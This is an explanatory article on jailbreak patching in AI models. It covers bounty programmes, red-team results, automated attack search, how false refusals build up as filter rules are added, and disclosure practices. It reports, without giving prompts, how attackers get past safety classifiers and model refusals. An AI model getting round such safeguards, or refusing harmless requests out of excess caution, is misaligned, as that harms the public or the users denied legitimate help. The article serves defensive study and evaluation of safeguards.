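*DARWIN* (2026) also trains a filter against an attacker that keeps changing. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of harmful material across nine benchmarks, more than any other filter in the comparison. This number has to be read alongside the share of harmless requests the filter refuses, because a filter that blocked everything would catch 100%.

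Training on prompts covers only the prompts that a person or program has already written. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a method meant to avoid this limit. The method searches for a small change to the model's internal activity that would make it comply with a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. One such change might have the same effect as many prompts, including ones nobody has thought of. If different jailbreaks share a last step inside the model, as Ball and colleagues' experiments suggested, this training could block that step.

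Wang and colleagues tested a model trained in this way. The published attack that had always beaten their original defender never worked on this model. But their attacking model succeeded on 39% of requests at the start of its training and 60% by the end, even though it was trained only against the original defender. Training against internal disturbances therefore stopped some attacks that were not used in that training, but many others still worked.

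The model also did badly on some tests of ordinary ability. It scored 24% on following instructions, compared with 60% for the original defender, and 4% on one of two programming tests, compared with 57%. Wang and colleagues don't give scores for an unprotected model, so it isn't clear how much of this damage the safety training caused.

More recent work tries to choose the disturbances better. *Steering Beyond the Support* simulates the internal activity of a jailbroken model without using any known jailbreaks because, according to the paper, defences trained on a fixed set of jailbreaks fail on attacks that differ from that set.

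Attackers who know how a defence works can also design attacks for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed such attacks against 12 published defences, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

### How false refusals add up

Every fix can also block people who ask harmless questions. Suppose the bookshop adds a new rule to its filter each time a customer tricks the chatbot, and each rule wrongly blocks one harmless question in 1,000. If the rules make their mistakes independently, the chance that a harmless question gets past k rules is 0.999^k. The last column of the table is for a customer who asks 20 harmless questions.

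| Rules | Harmless questions refused | Chance of at least one refusal in 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 86% |

Nobody would notice the first rule, but after 50 rules most such customers would run into a refusal. Fewer would if the rules tended to block the same harmless questions.

Whether the rules are worth the harmless questions they block depends on how many jailbreaks there are. If customers know only ten, ten rules stop them all and block 1% of harmless questions. If they know thousands, the fiftieth rule still blocks about as many harmless questions as the first did, but it leaves a determined customer with thousands of others to try.

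Developers can avoid much of this by retraining one filter instead of adding more and more rules. After each fix, Peng and colleagues reset the filter's threshold so that it refused no more of the training prompts than before. Refusals of real users' harmless prompts then rose only slightly. But the filter had also trained on harmless prompts from the same collection of conversations, so refusals would probably rise more with other users.

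The choice of training examples also affects how often a fixed filter blocks harmless requests. The original Sangfor filter wrongly blocked 18% of harmless requests in the gambling test. The fix reduced this to 1.5%, but only to 8.8% when Ming and colleagues trained solely on examples that were hard for the filter. Over all six fixes, most of the filter's scores on six general safety tests rose slightly, and the rest hardly fell. Repeated patching therefore doesn't have to make a filter block more and more harmless requests, at least over six rounds.

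False refusals are harder to avoid where harmful and harmless requests look alike, as in cybersecurity. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5, so the classifiers block a large fraction of requests to look for flaws that other tools can already find, and similar work that the company does not consider highly concerning.

### Extra computation and old flaws that return

Retraining Sangfor's filter takes about six hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. A leading chatbot is far larger and would cost much more to retrain, which is one reason to patch a filter instead. Each fix also adds 2,000 to 2,800 examples to a training set that began with about 200,000. At seven fixes a month, the set would roughly double in a year, and each retraining would take longer.

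A filter also uses computing power on every message, so developers have a reason to keep it small. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the classifiers in the company's products were smaller than those that outsiders had tested in a public challenge. The company also wanted the product classifiers to refuse fewer harmless requests, and it warned that both choices might make them easier to get past.

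Old flaws can also come back. Training a model on something new can overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *MetaDefense* (2025) tested this on a small model that an attacker could train further. Between 53% and 65% of jailbreaks got past five older defences after 20 passes through the attacker's data, and between 69% and 75% did after 100 passes. For the paper's own defence, the figure rose only from 2.0% to 2.4%. Retraining by an attacker is a harsher test than a developer's routine updates, but these results show that further training can undo a fix.

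The usual remedy is to keep training on the old jailbreaks. *COPA* (2026), which deals with prompt injections, mixes earlier attacks into each new round and prioritises those the model still gets wrong. Wang and colleagues started each fix from the original defender instead of training the latest version further. Sangfor also starts afresh each time, and its filter's score on classical Chinese never fell below 95 during the next five fixes. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025), which updates a defence while it is in use, reports that the defence still resisted one attack after adapting to another.

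A model can also forget useful abilities without its average score falling. Over two rounds of fixes, Wang and colleagues' defender continued to average about 56% on tests of ordinary ability. But its score fell from 60% to 54% on following instructions and from 75% to 68% on school mathematics, while it rose from 29% to 43% on one programming test.

### How deep do the fixes reach?

The bookshop could block one wording, a whole technique or the weakness behind all the techniques. Current fixes usually block more than one wording if the developer trains on many variants of the jailbreak and doesn't just search for matching text. They also block much of a technique, since Sangfor's fixes worked on other researchers' versions of the same disguises. But many attacks can still get through if attackers alter a technique in ways the developer didn't imitate.

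Few fixes seem to correct the underlying weakness. If they did, Sangfor's first five fixes should have protected much better against the sixth threat. Protection also tends to be limited to the subjects developers have worked on. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says the team needed about five hours to break a model on biological misuse but only about ten minutes to break the same model on other kinds of harm. Fixing a general weakness in how the model refuses requests should have helped with both.

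Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its plans for responding to jailbreaks. It expects to handle many of them by adjusting its classifiers, but says attacks that reveal fundamental vulnerabilities may require entirely new defences, which take much longer to build. Its draft severity scale also allows for jailbreaks that have no fix in the near term because they exploit a fundamental ability of the model.

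If each fix removes roughly one technique, the number of techniques matters far more than the number of prompts. Timm and colleagues' tests drew on 23 core strategies, so completely fixing one would remove about 4% of that list, a noticeable share. But the list contains only strategies that one team knew about, and attackers can invent more. Wang and colleagues' attacker started from ten papers and came up with a strategy that closely resembled an advanced published attack none of them had described. Sangfor dealt with 15 new threats in two months, though some were new kinds of harmful content rather than new techniques. Patching one technique at a time can leave fewer to find only if developers fix techniques faster than attackers invent them.

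## Are new jailbreaks getting harder to find?

If developers are blocking techniques faster than attackers invent them, each new jailbreak should take more work to find than the last. Nobody has published a discovery curve for an AI model, but since 2025 a few organisations have reported how long people searched and what they found. Breaking the best-defended systems now takes much longer than it did. It is less clear that patching has left fewer flaws to find, because developers also added new defences over the same period.

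### A private bounty and a public challenge

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's safeguards against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, uses language models to generate a large set of examples from it, and trains the classifiers on those examples.

Anthropic tested a prototype in the private bounty that produced 113 reports. It invited 405 people, and the 183 who took part actively spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% range: 3,242 to 7,417). To earn the top reward of $15,000, a participant had to find a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

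No report managed that. Nine answered more than six questions, but none answered more than five when graders required as much detail as an unguarded model gives. Anthropic thinks even these results overstate the attackers' success, because the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading. One report seemed to answer everything, but only because an ordinary programming error in the new defence let the model keep writing briefly after a classifier had flagged the answer.

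The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its success doesn't show that a usable product would have held out.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

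The public found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, while participants in the private bounty found none in 4,720. This difference is poor evidence that the public version was weaker, because if universal jailbreaks turned up once every 3,700 hours on average, a 4,720-hour search would still find none about 28% of the time. The public also got instant feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

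Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so new flaws can't explain the late successes. Participants may have learned from their failures, or tried harder after the company announced cash prizes on the third day. In either case, the results of the first five days poorly predicted those of the next two.

### One serious find in 1,736 hours

In May 2025, Anthropic opened a new invitation-only bounty for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums.

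Anthropic later compared four versions of the classifiers that outsiders had attacked. It counted an attack as a serious find if the attack got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Version | Queries | Serious finds | Finds per million queries | Finds that answered all eight | Product traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 | 0.073% |
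| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0.036% |
| First check uses the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.050% |

The oldest version judged answers without seeing the requests, and attackers had found ways to exploit this. Anthropic therefore built a classifier that reads each answer together with its request, and the rate at which attackers found serious jailbreaks fell by about half.

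The three newer versions had 8 serious finds in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If all the versions were equally hard to break, a gap at least this large in Anthropic's favour would occur about 4% or 5% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the redesign helped. The evidence is much weaker that the newest version is better than the two before it. Even at the oldest version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce one serious find or none about 12% of the time.

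Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two versions. It raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and showed participants sample questions with marking schemes. These changes should have helped attackers or encouraged them to try harder. But Anthropic also stopped limiting queries with a credit allowance, so participants may have used more queries for each idea. That would lower the number of jailbreaks found per query even if the system were no harder to break. Anthropic also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, so participants may have reported fewer of them.

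Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total on the newest version and made one serious find. The person who made it took 30 hours, only slightly more than the 27-hour average for the four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions on the oldest version, but these times leave out everyone who searched and failed. The total is therefore a better estimate of the time needed per serious find, though a single find makes it very uncertain.

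Anthropic says in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of the third version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The zeros in the table therefore don't mean that no universal jailbreak existed.

Attackers may also get worse answers. When Anthropic applied two of the attacks to a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A jailbreak that reduces the model's ability this much is less useful, but the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find others that reduce it less.

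### Bounties without published results

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) was the company's first bounty for jailbreaks that enable biological misuse, and it asked for one prompt that could pass a ten-level challenge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a prompt that answered five questions, half as many as the GPT-5 bounty required for the same reward. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned the bounties into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

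OpenAI may have raised the reward because universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or because it is more worried about them now that its models are more capable in biology. Prices for iPhone exploits are ambiguous in the same way. The number of successful attacks would be more informative, but OpenAI's announcements don't include it, and participants have to sign confidentiality agreements.

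No developer seems to have published what share of reports to a jailbreak bounty were duplicates, or how many new jailbreaks people found each month. Anthropic could probably work out both from the reports it already has. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how many different jailbreaks 113 reports describe.

A bounty is also weak evidence about jailbreaks it doesn't pay for. According to Anthropic, an external bounty on Claude Fable 5 ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. But the jailbreak behind the model's suspension in June was a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to a company statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

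### From ten minutes to seven hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak in two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The jailbreak had to get the system to answer requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

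The two times are for different tasks. On the earlier system, the expert found and applied a jailbreak that was already public, while the later system required a new one. If the first developer had blocked the public jailbreak, its system might also have taken hours to break. Much of the 40-fold increase could therefore come from blocking a single, easily found jailbreak. Blocking it would still help against people who only copy jailbreaks from the internet.

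AISI's experts also have access that ordinary attackers lack. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, its internal policies and the written reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off some defences so that they could test others separately. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours.

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still work on some recent systems. More capable models are not reliably better at resisting attacks. In one competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted them. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

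Models that anyone can download have improved least, because users can cheaply remove the model's training to refuse and switch off any separate classifier.

### System cards from September 2026

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the new model with its predecessor on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. OpenAI ran this test on the models alone, without the classifiers that guard its products.

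| Jailbreak prompts refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had attacking models write the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models. Astra's scores are more informative. Half of the prompts in each row came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Even if Astra refused every prompt from the other attackers, it must have refused at least 83% of this attacker's cybersecurity prompts to reach 91.5% overall. Its training therefore generalised to at least one new attacker.

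OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks of the whole system, including the classifiers. One part of this automated search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip just to run the model under attack. The jailbreaks that OpenAI had found in earlier versions did not return. But its search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company added defences against them. OpenAI doesn't say how many it found, so the computing time per jailbreak is unknown.

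Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock forbidden work without making the model much less capable. The companies could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, but OpenAI's own search could also use the model's private reasoning. OpenAI may therefore still have been finding flaws in a system that looked unbroken to the outside companies.

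Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest level on Anthropic's draft scale. The scale gives a jailbreak a lower score if attackers would need months of specialist work to find it, so there could still be many jailbreaks that are serious but hard to find.

### Fewer flaws or more defences?

A new layer of defence can make jailbreaks take much longer to find without fixing any flaw in the model. Suppose one idea in 100 gets past a model and an attacker can try ten ideas an hour, so finding a jailbreak takes 10 hours on average. If the developer adds a classifier that also stops 99 ideas in 100, and the two defences fail independently, only one idea in 10,000 gets past both, and finding a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours on average.

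That gain depends on the attacker not knowing which defence blocked an attempt. An attacker who knew might spend 10 hours finding a trick that gets past the model and another 10 finding one that gets past the classifier. If the two tricks worked together, the total would be 20 hours instead of 1,000. That four companies tested Astra and failed is therefore stronger evidence than the same result from ordinary users would be.

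In Anthropic's early tests, adding a layer of classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The model itself was the same in both cases, so depletion of its flaws can't explain the drop. On a sample of prompts from the private bounty, safety training cut the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

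OpenAI has also strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch since February, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-5.6 gained classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and Astra gained new training against jailbreaks. So an increase in the effort needed to break these systems can't be credited to patching alone.

Fixes have probably also left somewhat fewer jailbreaks to find. Developers have blocked many public jailbreaks, and OpenAI's repeat tests suggest that its fixes last. But OpenAI's searches for new techniques still succeed, and nobody has shown that they succeed less often for the same effort.

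Developers can also make jailbreaks harder to find by making their models refuse more requests. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, so some of the improvement may come from Astra being more cautious in general. More caution doesn't explain Anthropic's results, because its newer classifiers refused less product traffic than the oldest version did.

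### Well-defended subjects and the rest

Most of these hours and rewards concern weapons or cyberattacks, where developers have concentrated their defences. AISI often found the same system much easier to break on requests unrelated to biological misuse, and FAR.AI's team found the same with the model described in its talk. If patching generally left a model with fewer jailbreaks to find, these other subjects should have become harder too.

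The Claude results are also uneven. Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. These tests covered ordinary harms without jailbreaks, so they don't measure how hard a jailbreak is to find. But they suggest that stronger defences around a few dangerous subjects don't make the underlying model safer on everything else.

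GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception. It refused far more of the jailbreak prompts about violence than its predecessor did, even though OpenAI's special classifiers cover only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Training the model itself seems to have helped with subjects the classifiers don't cover.

Even within one subject, jailbreaks get answers to some forbidden requests much more easily than to others. In Anthropic's private bounty, more than 30 reports got an adequate answer to the easiest question, but only four got one to the hardest. If Anthropic had chosen ten questions like the easiest one, somebody might well have won the top reward. AISI found that systems sometimes answered a forbidden request without any jailbreak.

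### When machines do the searching

Hours of expert time are becoming a less useful measure of how hard jailbreaks are to find. Some participants in Anthropic's first bounty already used language models to develop their attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used automated attackers to make hundreds of thousands of attempts against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. FAR.AI's random search broke Grok 4.5 for about $58 on average, without needing an expert to choose the attacks.

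Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour. A jailbreak that takes ten minutes to find costs about $17, and one that takes seven hours costs $700. If an automated attacker can do the same work for a fortieth of the price, the second jailbreak also costs about $17. The attacker then pays about the same as before, even though the system takes an expert about 40 times as long to break. Cheaper searching can therefore cancel out progress in defence even if the system has no new flaws, just as better models found more bugs in the same browser code.

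Developers can use the same tools, and unlike outsiders, they can search before release, read the model's private reasoning, and train the model on whatever they find. Outsiders also risk losing their accounts if they send thousands of suspicious requests. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, the part of its search that OpenAI measured would have cost $200,000. Few attackers could afford that, though a different method might cost less.

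A developer could test whether jailbreaks are getting harder to find by running the same automated attacker against old and new systems with the same budget. OpenAI has run a similar test. It gave adaptive attackers, which change their approach after each reply, increasing numbers of attempts against several of its models, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training, so Astra could not simply have learned to resist these particular attackers. But OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that protect its products, and the attackers came from its own red-teaming exercises. Outsiders may search differently, and their tools will keep improving after the model's release.

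## When can safety by patching be relied on?

Nobody has shown that patching makes new jailbreaks rarer. But a jailbreak does harm only while it works, so a developer that fixes each one quickly can still protect people, even if attackers never run out of new ones.

### How long each jailbreak lasts

Suppose attackers find working universal jailbreaks at an average rate of r a day, and each one works for d days on average before the developer blocks it. The average number in working order is then r × d. In the same way, if ten customers an hour enter a bookshop and each stays six minutes, there is one customer in the shop on average. If jailbreaks turn up independently of each other, there are none in working order for a share e^(-rd) of the time. The share of time with at least one is therefore

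1 − e^(-rd)

If attackers find a new jailbreak every 10 days on average, and the developer takes 10 days to fix each one, attackers have a working jailbreak 63% of the time. Fixing each one in a day would cut that to 9.5%. So would slowing attackers to one discovery every 100 days, with the 10-day fixes unchanged. By this measure, fixing jailbreaks ten times faster helps as much as making discoveries ten times rarer, even if thousands of jailbreaks are left to find.

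The rate r depends on both the model and how much people search. Participants in Anthropic's bounty spent about 1,736 hours attacking the newest classifiers for one serious find. If equally skilled outsiders spent 174 hours a day attacking the same system, they would make such a find about every 10 days. If the number of searchers doubled, the developer would have to patch each find twice as fast to keep the share of time with an unpatched find the same.

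Jailbreaks don't really arrive independently, because people start making variants as soon as somebody publishes a new technique. If jailbreaks arrive in groups of five, at random but on average every 50 days, and each lasts 10 days, attackers have a working jailbreak only 18% of the time, although the average rate is still one every 10 days. But a developer facing five at once may take longer to fix them.

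The value of d also depends on how well the fixes generalise. If attackers can get a blocked jailbreak working again with small changes, the fix hasn't ended it, and the developer may have to patch it several times.

Developers publish little about how long their fixes take. Anthropic had its new classifier for Fable 5 ready within 18 days of the government's order, while the model was switched off. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms their severity.

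A quick fix may also be incomplete. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks in six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final fix. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks of the next model in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, and that OpenAI blocked the specific attacks. For searchers this skilled, r seems to be high, so a developer that wants to keep them out has to rely on very fast fixes.

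### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

The developer can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. Suppose attackers find a jailbreak every 10 days on average. The developer never learns about one in ten of them, and each of those keeps working until a new model replaces the old one 100 days later. If the developer takes 10 days to fix each of the others, attackers have a working jailbreak 85% of the time. Fixing the others in one day lowers this only to 66%, and fixing them instantly would lower it only to 63%. Once fixes are reasonably fast, the developer gains far more by finding the hidden jailbreaks than by speeding up fixes further.

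Attackers have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that AI models will help them with weapons and attack plans.

Researchers who want to help may also stay silent, because looking for harmful answers breaks developers' rules and could get them into legal trouble. Others report a jailbreak but get no substantive reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceX's AI division about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

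A new model can also have working jailbreaks from the day it comes out. *One jailbreak made headlines*, by the bounty firm 0DIN, reports that 11 jailbreaks already in the firm's catalogue worked on Fable 5 on the first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so the real drop is probably smaller. The jailbreaks may also have been narrow ones, which matter less.

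Developers can search their own records for unreported jailbreaks, and Anthropic analyses patterns of misuse after the event. But a jailbreak that gets past a classifier won't appear in that classifier's list of blocked requests. To catch it, the developer needs a second check that doesn't make the same mistakes.

### A safety case with daily patches

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose safeguards people can sometimes get past. It covers a novice with little relevant experience and a budget under $30,000, who would need an AI assistant's help for at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm.

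The developer updates its assistant and classifiers every 24 hours, training them on jailbreaks that its classifiers caught or that people reported or posted online. It pays for reports, and it buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice. In the example, experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. Each jailbreak therefore gives the novice about three useful answers before the next update blocks it.

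Suppose a project needs 60 answers and each jailbreak takes five days to find. With an unguarded model, the novice would get all 60 answers in 20 days. With safeguards but no patches, the novice would need only one jailbreak and would finish in 25 days. With daily patches, the novice would need 20 jailbreaks and about 120 days. Patching adds 95 days even though the twentieth jailbreak is just as easy to find as the first.

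Clymer and colleagues then estimate how much the delay reduces the risk. Their model assumes that

p_guarded(n/Q + E) = p_unguarded(n/Q)

Here p is the chance of success after a given time, n is the number of answers obtained, Q is the number the novice can use each day, and E is the extra time spent getting past the safeguards. In the example above, n is 60, Q is 3 and E is 100 days, so a novice with the guarded model is as likely to have succeeded after 120 days as one with the unguarded model after 20. Experts must also estimate how long novices would persist. If half would keep going for 20 days but only one in fifty for 120, the safeguards reduce the number who obtain all 60 answers by 96%.

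The developer measures E with a red team, which tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests chosen by experts. It tests account bans separately and adds the delay they would cause. Daily patching is hard to test because a red teamer who finds a universal jailbreak in the morning could get every answer by the evening, but a real novice could use only three in that time. The developer therefore patches during the test after every three successful answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

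If the red team hardly ever finds a jailbreak, the test provides little evidence about whether patching works. Clymer and colleagues suggest editing each jailbreak the team finds into several variants and giving each variant to a different tester. The developer can then see how far each tester gets before the patches stop them. This gives a steadier result, but variants of one jailbreak all come from the same technique, so they can't show how well the developer would cope with a different technique.

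The developer keeps testing after release, and gives itself a month to act if the risk seems likely to exceed the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards and couldn't be fixed. The risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still needed time to carry out their projects, so restricting access to the model within a month would be soon enough. But the three months come from example numbers that Clymer and colleagues chose for what they call a toy model, so a real developer would have to make its own estimates.

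The argument can hold even if jailbreaks never run out, but only if the red team learns about new ones as early as novices do. Its members may therefore search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. They would still miss a jailbreak that a skilled attacker passed privately to a novice. The developer must also be willing to withdraw a popular product if its patches fail. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 within a day, but on government orders.

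### One answer or sixty days of answers

Daily patches work in this example because the novice has to keep coming back. Someone who needs only one harmful answer can wait for the next jailbreak and use it before the developer patches it. The table applies the earlier formula to an attacker who hears about every new jailbreak immediately.

| New jailbreak | Each one lasts | Share of time with a working one | Average wait for the first chance | Days of use in a year |
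|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 days | 10 days | 63% | 4 days | 231 |
| Every 10 days | 1 day | 9.5% | 9 days | 35 |
| Every 100 days | 10 days | 9.5% | 90 days | 35 |

For a project that needs 60 days of use, fixing jailbreaks ten times faster helps about as much as making them ten times rarer. Either change stretches the project from about three months to more than a year and a half. But if the attacker needs only one answer, the faster fixes lengthen the average wait from 4 days to only 9, while the rarer jailbreaks lengthen it to 90. Against this kind of harm, a developer has to make jailbreaks hard to find.

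The number of questions matters less than how far apart in time the attacker has to ask them. An attacker who knew all 60 questions in advance could ask them in one afternoon and save the answers. A novice working in a laboratory probably couldn't, because the later questions depend on what went wrong that week.

Cyberattacks can need much less time. A jailbroken model might find a serious software flaw in one session, and the attacker would still know about the flaw after the jailbreak was blocked. Under its draft severity scale, Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's rating because of a single output, such as a critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open question, because the developer probably couldn't update its safeguards in time.

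### Hosted models and released weights

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so one update protects every user at once. Software companies usually have to wait for other people to install their fixes. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) cites Verizon's figures on software flaws that the US government lists as having been used by attackers. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

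Fixes can take even longer to reach phones. *Aftershock* (2026), a study of how attackers could use old Linux flaws against Android, measured the delay between a fix in Linux and its arrival in Android. The median delay was 21.5 days for the monthly versions of Android's kernel and 181 days for Google's Pixel phones, though the Pixel figure comes from only eight combinations of flaw and phone.

These delays are dangerous because AI can turn a published fix into an attack before users receive the fix, as Epoch AI found. The developer of a hosted model can also keep its fix secret, so Rescorla's argument against disclosure is weak for a jailbreak that works only on that model.

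A developer can't rely on patching after release to keep a model safe if its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are free to download. The developer can release a safer version, but it can't recall the old copies, and an attacker has no reason to replace one that works. Each jailbreak then lasts as long as the old model is useful. Attackers with the weights may not even need a jailbreak, since they can train the model to stop refusing. Clymer and colleagues leave these models out of their safety case, but mention another possible argument, that a model might help society withstand attacks, for example by finding and fixing flaws in important software.

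### Telling every developer

When a jailbreak transfers, one company's fix doesn't stop an attacker from using another company's model. Suppose four models could each help with an attack, and each has a working jailbreak 9.5% of the time. If these periods are independent, the attacker can use at least one of the models 33% of the time. If one company never fixes its jailbreaks, the attacker can soon use that company's model almost all the time. FAR.AI says in the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model.

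Publishing a jailbreak after the first company has fixed it could therefore expose the others. Someone needs to tell all of them first, but the reporting rules often make this difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite way to report a jailbreak. To report a jailbreak about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher has to be accepted into a private bounty and sign a confidentiality agreement. These agreements don't clearly allow the researcher to warn a second company about the same jailbreak.

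Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anybody can send a report without signing such an agreement, and may tell other affected companies as well, though Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Google says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he knows the system well but also has an interest in how it changes.)

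They propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them, tell every affected company at the same time and give them limited time for fixes before anything becomes public. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done something similar for software since 1988. The clearing house would also publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model and how long the fixes take. Outsiders could then estimate r and d for reported jailbreaks, which they can't do now.

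Parts of such a system existed by the end of 2026. Longpre and other researchers had argued that the disclosure practices used for security flaws should also cover AI safety problems. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre introduced FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns one report into a form suitable for every affected developer (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). They estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. Users can also send reports to the institute that runs the CERT center, which can coordinate fixes among several companies (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*). But at launch the tool was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it.

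Some developers also share jailbreaks directly with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members of the industry body, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have exchanged collections of jailbreaks under a voluntary agreement announced in March 2025. The Forum also planned to try sharing with companies that aren't members. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks they cover or how soon the companies that receive them act on them.

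Recipients also need to know which reports are urgent. In November the Forum proposed a common severity rating, and *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the scores that security teams already use for software flaws. Under a separate proposal from the Open Secure AI Alliance, organisations would confidentially report incidents involving AI agents, and the alliance would analyse the reports and notify those affected (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026).

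### Removing a whole class of flaws

Rewriting a program in Rust can remove many memory errors that nobody has found. Language models have no exact equivalent, but developers can screen a model's outputs, limit who can use it, or try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it.

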